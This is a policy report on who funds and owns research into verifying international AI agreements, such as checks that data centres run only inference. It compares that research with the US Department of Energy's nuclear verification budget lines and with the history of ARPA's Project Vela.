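# Who Funds and Owns AI Verification Research, Compared with Nuclear Verification

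## What counts as AI verification research, and what it means to own it

AI verification means checking whether a party keeps agreed rules on developing or using artificial intelligence, when the checker will not take that party's word for it. The parties might be two rival states under a treaty, or a regulator and a company. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Researchers design and build these mechanisms and try to defeat them.

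In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, by the count of the US think tank the Institute for Progress (IFP), called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do so. Two months later, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Neither arrangement includes a verification mechanism, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Researchers are therefore building tools for rules that no government has yet written, which makes it hard to say where the field ends and who should be responsible for it.

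### One claim to check

One claim that AI verification might check is that a data centre runs only already-trained models. Training produces a new model or improves an old one, while inference means running a finished model to answer requests. A government that has agreed to slow AI development might accept that a rival's data centres go on serving customers, but still want assurance that none of them is producing the next model. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a British hardware engineering firm that works on verification, includes "inference only" as one of three example claims. The other two are that a data centre serves one specific model that has passed certain tests, and that a training run follows agreed code and data.

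Researchers call the party that operates the hardware the "prover" and the party that demands evidence the "verifier." In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya assumes a worst case in which the prover is a government colluding with its companies to cheat, and the verifier is a government colluding with its companies to steal the prover's models and code. A useful method has to detect the cheating without exposing those models and code to the verifier.

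Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the problem into four checks. For the inference-only claim, the operator first hands over a list of the jobs it ran. The verifier then needs to establish that:

- the listed models really produced the listed outputs;
- the listed jobs have the properties that the rule requires, so that each one is in fact inference;
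- the known data centre did nothing else in its remaining chip time;
- no hidden data centre exists where the training could happen instead.

Hidden sites may be the hardest part of verification, because even perfect records of 90% of chips do little good if the other 10% are training a model. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect detection of hidden capacity to fail before other controls as violations require less computing power. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which used public sources to identify facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI searched only for large sites, so a determined government could find more.

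### The main approaches

- **Chip-based attestation**: a chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement about its identity, its location or the code it is running.
- **Recomputation**: the operator keeps records of its work, the verifier picks a random sample, and a secure computer runs those jobs again to see whether the results match.
- **Network monitoring**: devices on the data centre's cables ("network taps") make a fingerprint of the traffic, which the verifier can later compare with the declared work.
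- **Power monitoring**: sensors measure the electricity that the chips draw, and analysts check whether it fits the declared work.
- **AI inspectors**: an AI system that both sides trust examines confidential material and reports only an agreed answer.
- **Inspection**: people visit the site, count the chips and install cameras.
- **Whistleblowers**: legal protection and rewards encourage staff to report violations, and inspectors may also interview them.

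Recomputation takes less computing power than it might seem, because the verifier needs to check only a random sample of the operator's records. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance, however much work the data centre does. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that recomputation needs tens to hundreds of ordinary processors running continuously, for inference on Nvidia hardware that avoids one class of arithmetic operation. Sampling cannot reveal a job that the operator left out of the records, so designers pair it with network taps or power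 sensors.

Attestation has a different weakness, which is that it requires trust in whoever made the chip. Cankaya doubts that rival states will trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, or even their own. A Chinese inspector, for example, has little reason to believe a signature from a key that an American company installed. Cankaya therefore prefers taps and recomputation, done under physical guard on equipment that each side can cross-check.

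Koopmanschap and Barten tabulated eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include whistleblower protections, four include on-chip mechanisms, and only three include re-running declared workloads. The most common measures are the ones that need the least research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to monitor a site continuously. Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed need years of research and development, but that more physical access can often substitute for missing technology. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, while others would require major investment.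 Research funding matters most for the approaches that would replace people with instruments.

### Work that goes by similar names

Funders use "verification", "assurance" and "testing" loosely, and three neighbouring fields can inflate any total.

Model evaluations measure what an AI system can do, such as whether it can write attack code. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* treats the ability to verify largely as a matter of placing evaluation teams inside and alongside AI companies. Baker and colleagues also include evaluations in their framework, as part of the second check above, so the border between evaluation and verification research is a matter of judgement. Scher and Thiergart offer a workable way to draw it. An evaluation is trustworthy only if the test measures something real, the tested model is the one in actual use, and neither side steals secrets during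 the test. Meeting the first condition is evaluation research, and meeting the other two is verification.

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as their developers or users intend. It overlaps little with verification research. Scher and Thiergart consider designing AI systems that refuse to help break an international agreement, and they compare the difficulty of doing this for highly capable future systems with that of the general alignment problem.

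Formal proof shows mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University lists it alongside evaluations and tamper-evident records of which model ran. A proof about code doesn't show whether the operator ran that code, and of the three, only the records address that. Formal proof can still serve verification directly. Cankaya distrusts any software on a monitoring device unless it is formally verifiable or made by the side relying on it, so a grant to prove a network tap's software correct funds verification research.

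GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) also applies the phrase "trust but verify" to a domestic law, California's SB 53, under which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies check the claims. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. By that standard, the field includes money for a tool that lets a regulator test company reports against the company's computers, but not money for the regulator to collect those reports.

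### The narrow count and the broad count

Any funding total for the field depends on the counting rule, and this report goes by the funder's stated purpose. The **narrow count** is money given expressly for verifying agreements or rules on AI between parties that do not trust each other. The **broad count** adds money for technology that verification could reuse.

Technique alone would be a poor guide to what counts as AI verification research. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a recomputation protocol that lets a cloud customer check that a provider performed the training or inference it sold. The technique would suit a treaty, but the purpose is commercial, so the paper's funding belongs only in the broad count. Cankaya himself points to such commercial uses in a call for volunteers, *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*.

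Classifying projects by stated purpose also has a weakness, since the same project can be described as "hardware security" in one application and "treaty verification" in another. The broad count has no clear limit, because a treaty inspectorate could reuse cameras, power meters and network switches too. It is meaningful only if limited to money for developing ways to report or prove something about AI chips and the work they do. Three cases show how the rule applies.

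**A chip location check for export control.** The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require chipmakers to track advanced AI processors and notify the government if they suspect that the chips have reached prohibited users (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). The draft allows facility inspections, company attestations or a "ping", in which the chip signals its location (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). In one version, servers around the world time the chip's signed replies, and anyone who extracted the chip's key could fake its position. The US chip industry's trade association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster says that Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could track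 its chips. In early December 2026, congressional leaders cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence package, which Congress still had to pass (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*).

Money for such a check belongs only in the broad count, because one country imposes the rule and the rule concerns where goods go. The technology could be reused, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) presents export control as an opportunity to test mechanisms that could later support AI agreements. If a funder paid for the same ping so that two treaty partners could count each other's chips, the grant would enter the narrow count.

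Confidential computing keeps data hidden while a chip processes it. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains that it builds on platform attestation, which lets a chip prove that it is, say, a genuine Nvidia product with the latest security updates, and that it also lets outsiders check what code is running in the protected area. Even without a treaty, chipmakers can sell this to customers who worry about the confidentiality of their data. Spending on it belongs in the broad count, but is hard to measure because the feature is one part of a chip's design. A project to harden the feature against a hostile state would belong in the narrow count if the funder gave that reason. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against such an attacker.

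AI agents are systems that take actions by themselves, such as running code or browsing the web. A grant to measure how often they break into other computers funds an evaluation, so it belongs in neither count, however important the result. It would belong in the narrow count if the researchers had to prove to a distrustful outsider that the agent they tested is the one a company deploys.

### Ownership as five roles

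An institutional owner is a body with the mandate to set requirements for the research, fund it over many years and deliver usable tools. Owning the field involves five roles, which different organisations can hold.

*Setting requirements* means deciding which claims to check, against what kind of cheater, with what chance of detection and at what cost. Academics can draft requirements, but only a government can commit a state to them. Amodo asks companies and governments which claims matter most, because some tools serve only one claim. Cankaya had no official specification to work from, so he wrote his own and asked readers to correct it. He proposed that the equipment should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and take weeks or months to install. Chinese and Western researchers have also worked on turning policy goals into checkable claims in *US-China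 Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which notes that practical arrangements will need engagement with public authorities.

*Paying* is the easiest role to see. Baker and colleagues name government AI safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the US defence research agency, as possible sources of funds. Paying makes a body a funder, but an owner must also stay involved through repeated redesigns of a prototype.

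*Performing the research* currently falls to nonprofits, universities and small companies. DARPA's AI Forge, a wider AI programme, shows that an agency can clearly separate setting requirements from doing the research. DARPA (2026) settled the research challenges with eight frontier AI companies, chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and other government bodies, then invited universities to solve them.

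*Holding the test facilities* means controlling the real equipment on which others try to break a tool. Lucid Computing, a private startup, operates a testbed of servers with Nvidia H100 chips. The government funds a red team to try to defeat the tools there. The red team has authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including negative ones.

*Putting the tools into use* covers installation, daily operation and the response to an alarm. Cankaya notes that a failed check could mean cheating, a software fault or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, and that the two sides need an agreed procedure for finding out which. A research laboratory cannot agree to that procedure on behalf of two states. Export control is further along, since Nvidia has said it will require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its location tracking.

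No organisation described here holds all five roles for AI agreements. Some performers would like a government to take on more. The head of Amodo argues in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that Britain's AI Security Institute should join existing projects and then start its own, and he acknowledges that his firm stands to gain.

### Announced, awarded and spent money

A programme's funding can be reported as what the funder says it will make available (announced), what it has committed to named recipients (awarded), or what those recipients have paid out (spent). If a foundation announces $10 million over three years and signs $6 million of grants in the first year, and its grantees spend $2 million by December, all three figures are accurate, but the largest is five times the smallest. A prize widens the gap further, because the funder pays only if somebody wins. Government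 budgets have a similar sequence, from the president's request to the sum that Congress enacts, and the Department of Energy's nuclear verification lines have both a requested and an enacted figure.

The awarded sum is usually the most useful figure for comparisons, because it is tied to a specific recipient and purpose. Multi-year grants need to be divided by their length in years before they can be compared with an annual budget. Money that passes through an intermediary should count only once, because if a foundation gives $1 million to a fund and the fund grants it to a laboratory, the foundation and the fund may both truthfully report the $1 million.

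In-kind contributions of hardware, computing time or staff often have no published price. The measurements in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a power-monitoring study, come from an Nvidia H200 chip and current sensors that Amodo provided, and the acknowledgements give no value for either. An accountant could use the chip's purchase price, the rental price of the hours used, or what the researcher would have spent to build an equivalent instrumented setup, and would get three different results. These missing values matter because the projects are small. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their network device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, so a few borrowed servers or a month of a specialist's time could be a large share of such a project's cost. Unless the giver states a value, the defensible course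 is to list the contribution beside the cash but leave it out of the total.

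## What the Department of Energy spends on nuclear verification

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Department of Energy that builds and maintains nuclear warheads. It also works to keep nuclear weapons from spreading and runs the main US programmes that develop nuclear verification tools. Every year the department sends Congress a "congressional justification", which lists the amount it requests for each programme alongside the amounts Congress enacted for the two previous years. The latest one covers fiscal year 2027 (FY2027), which runs from October 2026 to September 2027.

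NNSA requested $32.8 billion for fiscal year 2027, including $27.4 billion for weapons, according to the Department of Energy's *National Nuclear Security Administration Overview FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation account, for which it requested $2.39 billion, funds its verification programmes, but most of that money pays for other work. NNSA uses the account to remove highly enriched uranium from other countries, replace medical devices that contain radioactive material, train foreign police who hunt nuclear smugglers, and keep a team ready to disable a nuclear device. The largest single request, $650.6 million, is for counterterrorism and counterproliferation. Some of that pays for evaluating the nuclear weapons knowledge in frontier AI models, which is not verification.

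### The five budget lines

Five lines pay for work that could count as nuclear verification. Monitoring and Verification belongs to a programme called Nonproliferation and Arms Control, and the other four make up NNSA's nonproliferation research and development (R&D) programme. These are their sums in millions of dollars, from the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*:

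| Budget line | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and Verification | 118.1 | 102.8 | 104.0 |
| Proliferation Detection | 305.7 | 300.0 | 296.2 |
| Nuclear Detonation Detection | 309.5 | 309.0 | 318.4 |
| Forensics R&D | 37.8 | 37.8 | 30.0 |
| Nonproliferation Stewardship Program | 124.9 | 162.0 | 174.4 |
| *The four R&D lines together* | 777.9 | 808.8 | 819.0 |

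Through Monitoring and Verification, NNSA supports the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites to check that countries do not divert material to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, cover 190 countries. NNSA is also helping the agency verify the state of Iran's nuclear programme after the US military operations Midnight Hammer and Epic Fury. It develops safeguards equipment and has built Project Carousel, a uranium enrichment platform where staff can try out new methods. The rest of the work is traditional arms control. NNSA develops ways to monitor warheads, the production of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb) and chemical weapons, and it trains the experts who would do the monitoring under a future treaty.

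Under Proliferation Detection, the national laboratories develop sensors and analysis methods for finding and describing foreign weapons programmes. The laboratories look for signs of uranium or plutonium production, and of the assembly, transport, storage and dismantlement of warheads. NNSA also uses this budget line to fund testbeds, field experiments, and AI models that the laboratories train on their own data to spot a weapons programme early.

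Through Nuclear Detonation Detection, NNSA builds satellite sensors to detect nuclear explosions and funds research on the seismic waves and radioactive particles that underground tests give off. The work grew out of Project Vela, a Cold War research programme on detecting nuclear tests. Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories received about two-thirds of the money in FY2026. The Department of Energy wants $9.4 million more in FY2027, partly to improve detection of low-yield tests that countries try to hide.

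Forensics R&D, the smallest of the five, develops ways to analyse seized nuclear material, or the debris of an explosion, and work out where it came from. The department proposes to cut forensics funding by 21% in favour of other research.

### Why no line equals arms control verification

The table does not show what the United States spends to verify arms control agreements, partly because Monitoring and Verification covers different kinds of agreement. Its $102.8 million funds both tools for IAEA inspectors at civilian reactors and training for Americans who may one day count Russian warheads, and only the training concerns arms control.

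The R&D lines raise a harder problem, because NNSA wants much of this technology to work without any agreement. The Department of Energy describes Proliferation Detection as building American capabilities to monitor foreign weapons development "irrespective of treaties or agreements." A country monitored without an agreement has made no commitments and grants no access. The department also lists warfighting and intelligence among the missions that research on foreign stockpiles supports, and the satellite sensors serve nuclear warfighting and "space control" as well as test-treaty monitoring.

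The same instrument can often serve both treaty verification and intelligence. A seismometer that detects a secret underground explosion provides evidence of a treaty violation if the country has accepted a test ban, and ordinary intelligence if it hasn't. The budget doesn't divide the cost between the two uses.

The department also changes how it describes the same work. In its FY2026 list of priorities, it wrote that the satellite payloads support "treaty monitoring and military missions", and a year later the same entry read "monitoring and military missions." The department still lists treaty monitoring as a purpose elsewhere in the FY2027 document, so the payloads probably do what they did before. As with AI grants, a total for "treaty verification" based on stated purpose could fall just because the wording changed.

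### A low, a middle and a high figure

Three totals are more useful than one here, each with a stated boundary.

The low figure covers arms control verification alone. In earlier budgets, NNSA had a line called Nuclear Verification, separate from its work on IAEA safeguards. Congress enacted $73.6 million for it in FY2024 and $70.8 million in FY2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification*. The FY2027 layout drops this line and regroups the money, but the FY2025 total for Nonproliferation and Arms Control is $227.0 million in both layouts, so readers can work out roughly where the money went.

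The old $41.7 million line for export controls has a new name but the same amount. The other three old lines (Nuclear Verification, safeguards, and civil nuclear cooperation) were therefore reorganized into two new ones. NNSA now describes the warhead work under Monitoring and Verification in almost the same words it used for Nuclear Verification, so it is reasonable to assume that all $70.8 million of Nuclear Verification funding moved there. If so, the remaining $47 million or so of Monitoring and Verification is safeguards money, the other half of the safeguards money went into civil nuclear cooperation, and Nuclear Verification made up 60% of Monitoring and Verification in FY2025.

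A reasonable low estimate of the Department of Energy's spending on nuclear verification in FY2026 is about $62 million. Congress enacted $102.8 million for Monitoring and Verification, and 60% of that is $61.6 million. A second method starts from the $65.2 million that NNSA requested for Nuclear Verification. Congress enacted 96% of the request for the programme as a whole, and applying that percentage gives $62.5 million.

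The middle figure is the whole Monitoring and Verification line, which adds safeguards support and the work on Iran. The high figure adds all four R&D lines. In millions of dollars:

| Figure | What it includes | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Arms control verification: warheads, fissile material production, chemical weapons | 70.8 | about 62 (estimate) | about 62 (estimate) |
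| Middle | The low figure plus IAEA safeguards support and monitoring of Iran | 118.1 | 102.8 | 104.0 |
| High | The middle figure plus all nonproliferation R&D | 896.0 | 911.5 | 923.0 |

The middle figure best matches the narrow count for AI, because nearly all of it is expressly for verification. The high figure resembles the broad count, and it is generous because it includes satellite hardware, forensics and work to maintain expertise in uranium enrichment. A stricter count could add only Proliferation Detection to the middle figure, for a total of $402.8 million in FY2026.

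The low figure could be too high or too low. It includes some work on chemical weapons, but it leaves out any Proliferation Detection research that would help inspectors verify a warhead treaty. The department does not say how much of that research there is.

All three figures also include spending that isn't research. NNSA uses money in the low figure to run exercises, train staff and refurbish a building. Part of the high figure pays for manufacturing satellite payloads that the military will use. The figures therefore cover both developing verification tools and staying ready to use them, while the AI sums in later sections are mostly for research.

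None of the three covers the budgets of the international bodies that do the checking. Member states fund the IAEA's safeguards budget and the budget of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which runs a worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear explosions. Both budgets mainly pay for operations: inspectors' visits, laboratory analysis, and the upkeep of equipment and stations. They would be the right comparison for a working AI inspectorate, but not for research on how one could do its job. NNSA's funding supports the IAEA's work when American laboratories give the agency new tools and expertise.

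### Spending to keep expertise alive

The Nonproliferation Stewardship Program has grown faster than any other R&D line. Congress enacted $124.9 million for it in FY2025 and $162.0 million in FY2026, and the department has requested $174.4 million for FY2027, 40% more than in FY2025. NNSA spends the money mainly to ensure that the laboratories still employ people who know from the inside how a weapons programme works. Very little goes to detectors or monitoring methods.

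The Department of Energy's case for this spending starts with the decline of the American nuclear industry. Since the Cold War, the United States has closed or shrunk much of the infrastructure that made nuclear material, and few laboratory staff now have hands-on experience of enriching uranium, handling it, or developing and testing weapons. But to recognise a hidden enrichment plant from a few traces, an analyst needs to know what such a plant consumes, what it emits and what it looks like when it runs badly. The department also argues that advances in manufacturing and computing have opened new routes to a bomb that American experts need to understand.

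NNSA is building small working versions of the processes it wants to detect. Staff will learn to operate enrichment technology at the Advanced Testbed and Operations Learning Laboratory. At the Uranium Production and Weaponization Testbed, they will convert uranium chemically and make components from it at pilot scale. A third project, the Uranium Science and Technology Center, includes a trial scheme for passing on knowledge of uranium conversion "before the permanent loss of critical expertise." NNSA also has a separate plutonium effort and a leadership programme that will take in its fourth group of trainees in FY2027.

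The equipment for the enrichment work is expensive. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, the centre of that work, received $58.9 million of the Stewardship money in FY2026, more than a third of the total. Nearly all of the increase the department wants for FY2027 would go to upgrading a classified supercomputer there that scientists use to model gas centrifuges.

It is debatable whether the Stewardship programme counts as verification spending, because inspectors will never take its products into foreign plants. But the people who design inspectors' instruments depend on knowledge that would otherwise be lost as experts retire, and that could not be rebuilt quickly for a new treaty. The high figure therefore includes the programme. Without it, the FY2026 total falls from $911.5 million to $749.5 million.

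### Who holds the five roles

In nuclear verification several bodies share the five roles of ownership, and NNSA has a part in almost all of them.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026), Congress generally authorises NNSA's funding in the annual defence policy act and then provides the money in a separate appropriations act. Under the proposed text of the law, the nonproliferation money will "remain available until expended." NNSA would not have to return what it has not spent by the end of September, so a laboratory could plan an experiment that takes several years.

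Congress may also appropriate less because of the unspent money. In FY2026 the individual nonproliferation lines added up to $2.416 billion, but Congress appropriated $2.367 billion, and NNSA had to cover the $49.0 million difference from earlier years' balances.

NNSA sets most of the requirements together with the agencies that will use the results. For example, it works out the delivery schedule for satellite sensors with the US Space Force. Congress sometimes sets a requirement itself. In an example unrelated to verification, Congress used the defence act for 2019 to require NNSA to eliminate all blood irradiators that use radioactive cesium from the United States by the end of 2027, and NNSA had removed 389 of the 436 by December 2025. This shows how closely a legislature can direct an agency that it funds every year.

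The national laboratories, which are government sites run by contractors, do most of the research. NNSA's contractors employ about 60,000 people across all its laboratories, plants and other sites, most of whom work on weapons. In FY2026 five laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Sandia) received 70% of the money for Nonproliferation and Arms Control. NNSA's Washington headquarters kept about 6%.

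Universities take part through four consortia, each linking several universities with the laboratories. Three work on proliferation detection and the fourth on forensics, and NNSA plans to choose a new forensics consortium in FY2027. The universities do basic research on problems that NNSA's programmes identify. They also supply recruits to the laboratories, and the Department of Energy describes the consortia as a "pipeline" of nuclear scientists and engineers. The department does not publish a separate figure for its spending on the consortia. A smaller scheme with a similar aim, the NNSA Graduate Fellowship Program, would get $4.5 million from the nonproliferation account.

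NNSA also owns the test facilities. The most important for arms control is the Pantex Monitoring and Verification Test Facility, at the Texas plant where the United States assembles and dismantles its warheads. An inspector must confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it works, and the host must be sure that no secrets leak, a constraint that AI verification shares. At Pantex, NNSA can test, demonstrate and rehearse methods for meeting this constraint where the warheads are.

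The test facility at Pantex costs little compared with the rest of the Nonproliferation and Arms Control account. Pantex as a whole received $9.7 million from the account in FY2026, down from $12.9 million the year before, and only some of that was for the facility. NNSA promised to "complete significant refurbishment" of the facility in both its FY2026 and FY2027 requests, so either the work has slipped or NNSA is doing it in stages.

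NNSA has a smaller part in the last role, putting tools into use. The military uses the satellite sensors, which NNSA helps to test in orbit, and IAEA inspectors use the safeguards equipment. The warhead monitoring tools have no regular user, and NNSA pays to keep them ready in case the United States negotiates an agreement with Russia, China or another country. NNSA is therefore an institutional owner in the sense used here, although this does not guarantee that anyone will ever use the tools it builds.

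### What Congress has done with the FY2027 request

The president's budget request does not reliably predict what NNSA will get. For FY2026 the department asked for $746.7 million for nonproliferation R&D, and Congress enacted $808.8 million, including nearly twice the request for forensics. For Nonproliferation and Arms Control, the department asked for $221.0 million and received $212.0 million. The timing is also uncertain. The FY2026 act became law almost four months into the fiscal year, on 23 January 2026, the date of the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026).

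Congressional committees have split over the FY2027 request. In June the armed services committees of both chambers backed the full $2.39 billion for nonproliferation, but their bills only authorise spending. The House Appropriations Committee, which writes the bills that provide money, had approved $2.08 billion in May, $304.8 million (13%) below the request. The committee wrote that the reductions would make foreign countries less dependent on the United States and refocus the programme that secures nuclear material abroad. If the cut fell evenly on every line, Monitoring and Verification would get about $91 million. The committee's bill makes reductions across numerous programmes, but an even cut is unlikely given its explanation.

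In the report accompanying the bill, the same House committee also encouraged NNSA to share its laboratories' knowledge of secure and tamper-resistant hardware with commercial AI chipmakers. The Congressional Research Service lists the suggested routes as partnerships, joint research agreements and prize competitions. Chip-based attestation depends on tamper resistance, so NNSA already has some expertise that AI verification could use. The committee's wording does not require NNSA to act, and the service mentions no funding for it.

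The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its draft energy bill on 12 November. The draft would give the Department of Energy $54.2 billion and NNSA more than the House bill would, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*. By late November, the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate had passed none, according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

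A stopgap law funds the government at largely FY2026 levels until 11 December, so the FY2026 column in the tables above is the best guide to what NNSA can currently spend. The White House budget office has sent Congress a list of exceptions for a further stopgap that would last until 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so that delay would let them reopen the spending levels before the FY2027 figures are final.

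## Project Vela and the origins of nuclear verification research

In 1959 no American agency owned nuclear verification research as NNSA largely does today. The Air Force ran a secret system for detecting Soviet tests, and the Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons. Seismology was a small university field with outdated instruments. The Department of Defense then gave the research to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), a small office less than two years old. ARPA's programme, Project Vela, has become a model for people who want similar work on AI. Amodo, for example, cites both Vela and a 1988 US-Soviet experiment as inspiration.

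### The question that prompted it

In 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to discuss whether they could monitor a ban on nuclear tests. They saw few problems and proposed a fairly simple network of monitoring stations. Within a few months, American tests had undermined their confidence. Tests that summer showed how hard it was to detect explosions at high altitude, and another series that autumn showed similar problems with detecting them underground.

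The Eisenhower administration was negotiating a nuclear test ban and needed the monitoring scheme to work. James Killian, the president's science adviser, set up a panel on underground detection, while another group studied detection at high altitudes. Both called for intensive research. In April 1959, Killian and the heads of the agencies concerned assigned the research to the Department of Defense. The Atomic Energy Commission had much of the expertise, but senior people there bitterly opposed any limit on testing. Herbert York, the Pentagon's research chief and ARPA's supervisor, wanted the existing pause in testing to continue, so choosing the Pentagon also meant choosing people who wanted the tools to work.

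The secretary of defense assigned the research to ARPA on 2 September 1959, and ARPA issued its first work order in October. Eisenhower took a close interest and hoped above all for monitoring stations that could run without staff. His administration wanted the research to be open enough for Soviet scientists to see the results.

### Three programmes and their cost

ARPA divided Vela by where the explosion happened and where the detector stood:

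- *Vela Uniform* covered underground explosions, mainly through seismology.
- *Vela Sierra* used instruments on the ground to look for high-altitude explosions, for example by their light or radio waves.
- *Vela Hotel* put detectors on satellites to watch for explosions at high altitude and in space.

Seismologists in Vela Uniform had to tell explosions from earthquakes and estimate the size of an explosion from far away. The rock around a bomb strongly affects the signal, so ARPA sponsored nuclear and chemical explosions in different materials. Researchers also studied "decoupling", a way to cheat by setting off a bomb in a large cavity that muffles the shock.

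ARPA also paid for 125 standard seismographs in about forty countries, many at universities, and sent repair teams to the stations about every six months. The network gave seismologists around the world comparable records, which improved both earthquake science and the detection of nuclear tests, although it was not designed to police a treaty.

The budget grew about ninefold in three years:

| Fiscal year | Vela budget, millions of dollars | In 2026 prices, millions of dollars |
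|---|---|---|
| 1960 | about 8 | about 90 |
| 1961 | about 40 | about 450 |
| 1963 | about 70 | about 770 |
| 1973 | about 7 | about 55 |

The 1963 figure is an estimate, based on Vela's budget being about three times the $23.4 million that ARPA had that year for Project AGILE, its research on guerrilla warfare. The 1973 figure leaves out research on how a country might evade detection. The last column adjusts for inflation using consumer prices, which are about eleven times as high as in the early 1960s. Prices across the whole economy are only about eight times as high, and using them would put the 1963 budget at about $560 million.

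At its height, Vela took more than a quarter of ARPA's money, and its budget, adjusted for consumer price inflation, was close to the $808.8 million that Congress enacted for all of NNSA's nonproliferation research in FY2026. Its first $8 million came from emergency funds and money moved from other programmes, so ARPA could start without waiting for a normal budget cycle.

ARPA had no laboratories for this work and rarely more than a hundred staff. It relied on several government agencies to manage about forty major contracts for Vela Uniform, because no single centre had all the necessary skills. The Air Force, the US Geological Survey and universities took part. The Air Force managed the satellite programme, Los Alamos designed the detectors and a private company, TRW, built the spacecraft.

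The satellites did far better than their planners expected. York had argued that monitoring space would be neither simple nor cheap, and rockets of the time often failed. ARPA therefore planned ten satellites to test whether detection from orbit was feasible, at a cost that had reached about $80 million by the first launch. The first pair showed that it was, and worked for three times their design life. TRW had traded its usual fee for payments tied to performance, and earned the maximum $100,000 for the first pair's time in orbit.

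ARPA then spaced out the later launches so that engineers could improve the detectors, although the Air Force at first objected. By 1970 the programme had cost $155 million, less than twice the price of the planned feasibility test, and had given the United States a working system that lasted well into the 1970s.

### Vela came before the treaty

Vela began almost four years before governments signed the test ban treaty in August 1963, although the Institute for Progress describes it as a project to verify that treaty. Vela's founders were working towards a comprehensive ban. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, Eisenhower's efforts to negotiate a treaty failed. Kennedy also sought a comprehensive ban but settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

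Vela Uniform, the largest part of the programme, dealt with underground tests, the only kind that the 1963 treaty allowed. The satellites fit the institute's description better because they were designed to detect explosions that the treaty banned, but the first pair reached orbit in October 1963, two months after the signing. The treaty also led ARPA to add research on detecting underwater tests.

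Vela may still have helped bring the treaty about. Robert Sproull, who became ARPA's director in 1963, believed there would have been no treaty without it. In his account, the military chiefs had to assure Congress that the country would be safe, and they could do so because ARPA had earned a reputation for not exaggerating what it could detect. Sproull had an obvious interest in crediting ARPA. If he is right, Vela helped by offering a credible promise of future tools, since its satellites had not yet flown.

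### What held Vela back

Vela had enough money in its early years but was slow to spend it. ARPA depended on military offices to sign its contracts, and those offices did their own work first. In 1960 ARPA's director, General Austin Betts, found that this had caused a six-month backlog.

Expertise was a harder problem for ARPA, because the Air Force office that ran the secret detection system knew far more about the subject and had expected to manage Vela itself. "Nobody in our place knew as much," said Jack Ruina, ARPA's director from 1961 to 1963. Vela's staff could work without entering Soviet test sites, but they needed the office's classified data to set research priorities, and getting access to it was one of Ruina's most serious difficulties.

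ARPA eased the shortage of expertise outside government by giving seismology far more money than the field had ever had. By Sproull's account, the funding replaced instruments that belonged in the "Dark Ages". This took several years, so large amounts of data arrived only after the push for a comprehensive ban had faded.

As an agency for early research, ARPA did not want to run monitoring systems permanently. It planned to transfer the seismograph network to the US Coast and Geodetic Survey, but the transfer was delayed. It transferred the satellites in 1970. ARPA kept the research on detecting underground tests, which it intended to end during fiscal year 1974.

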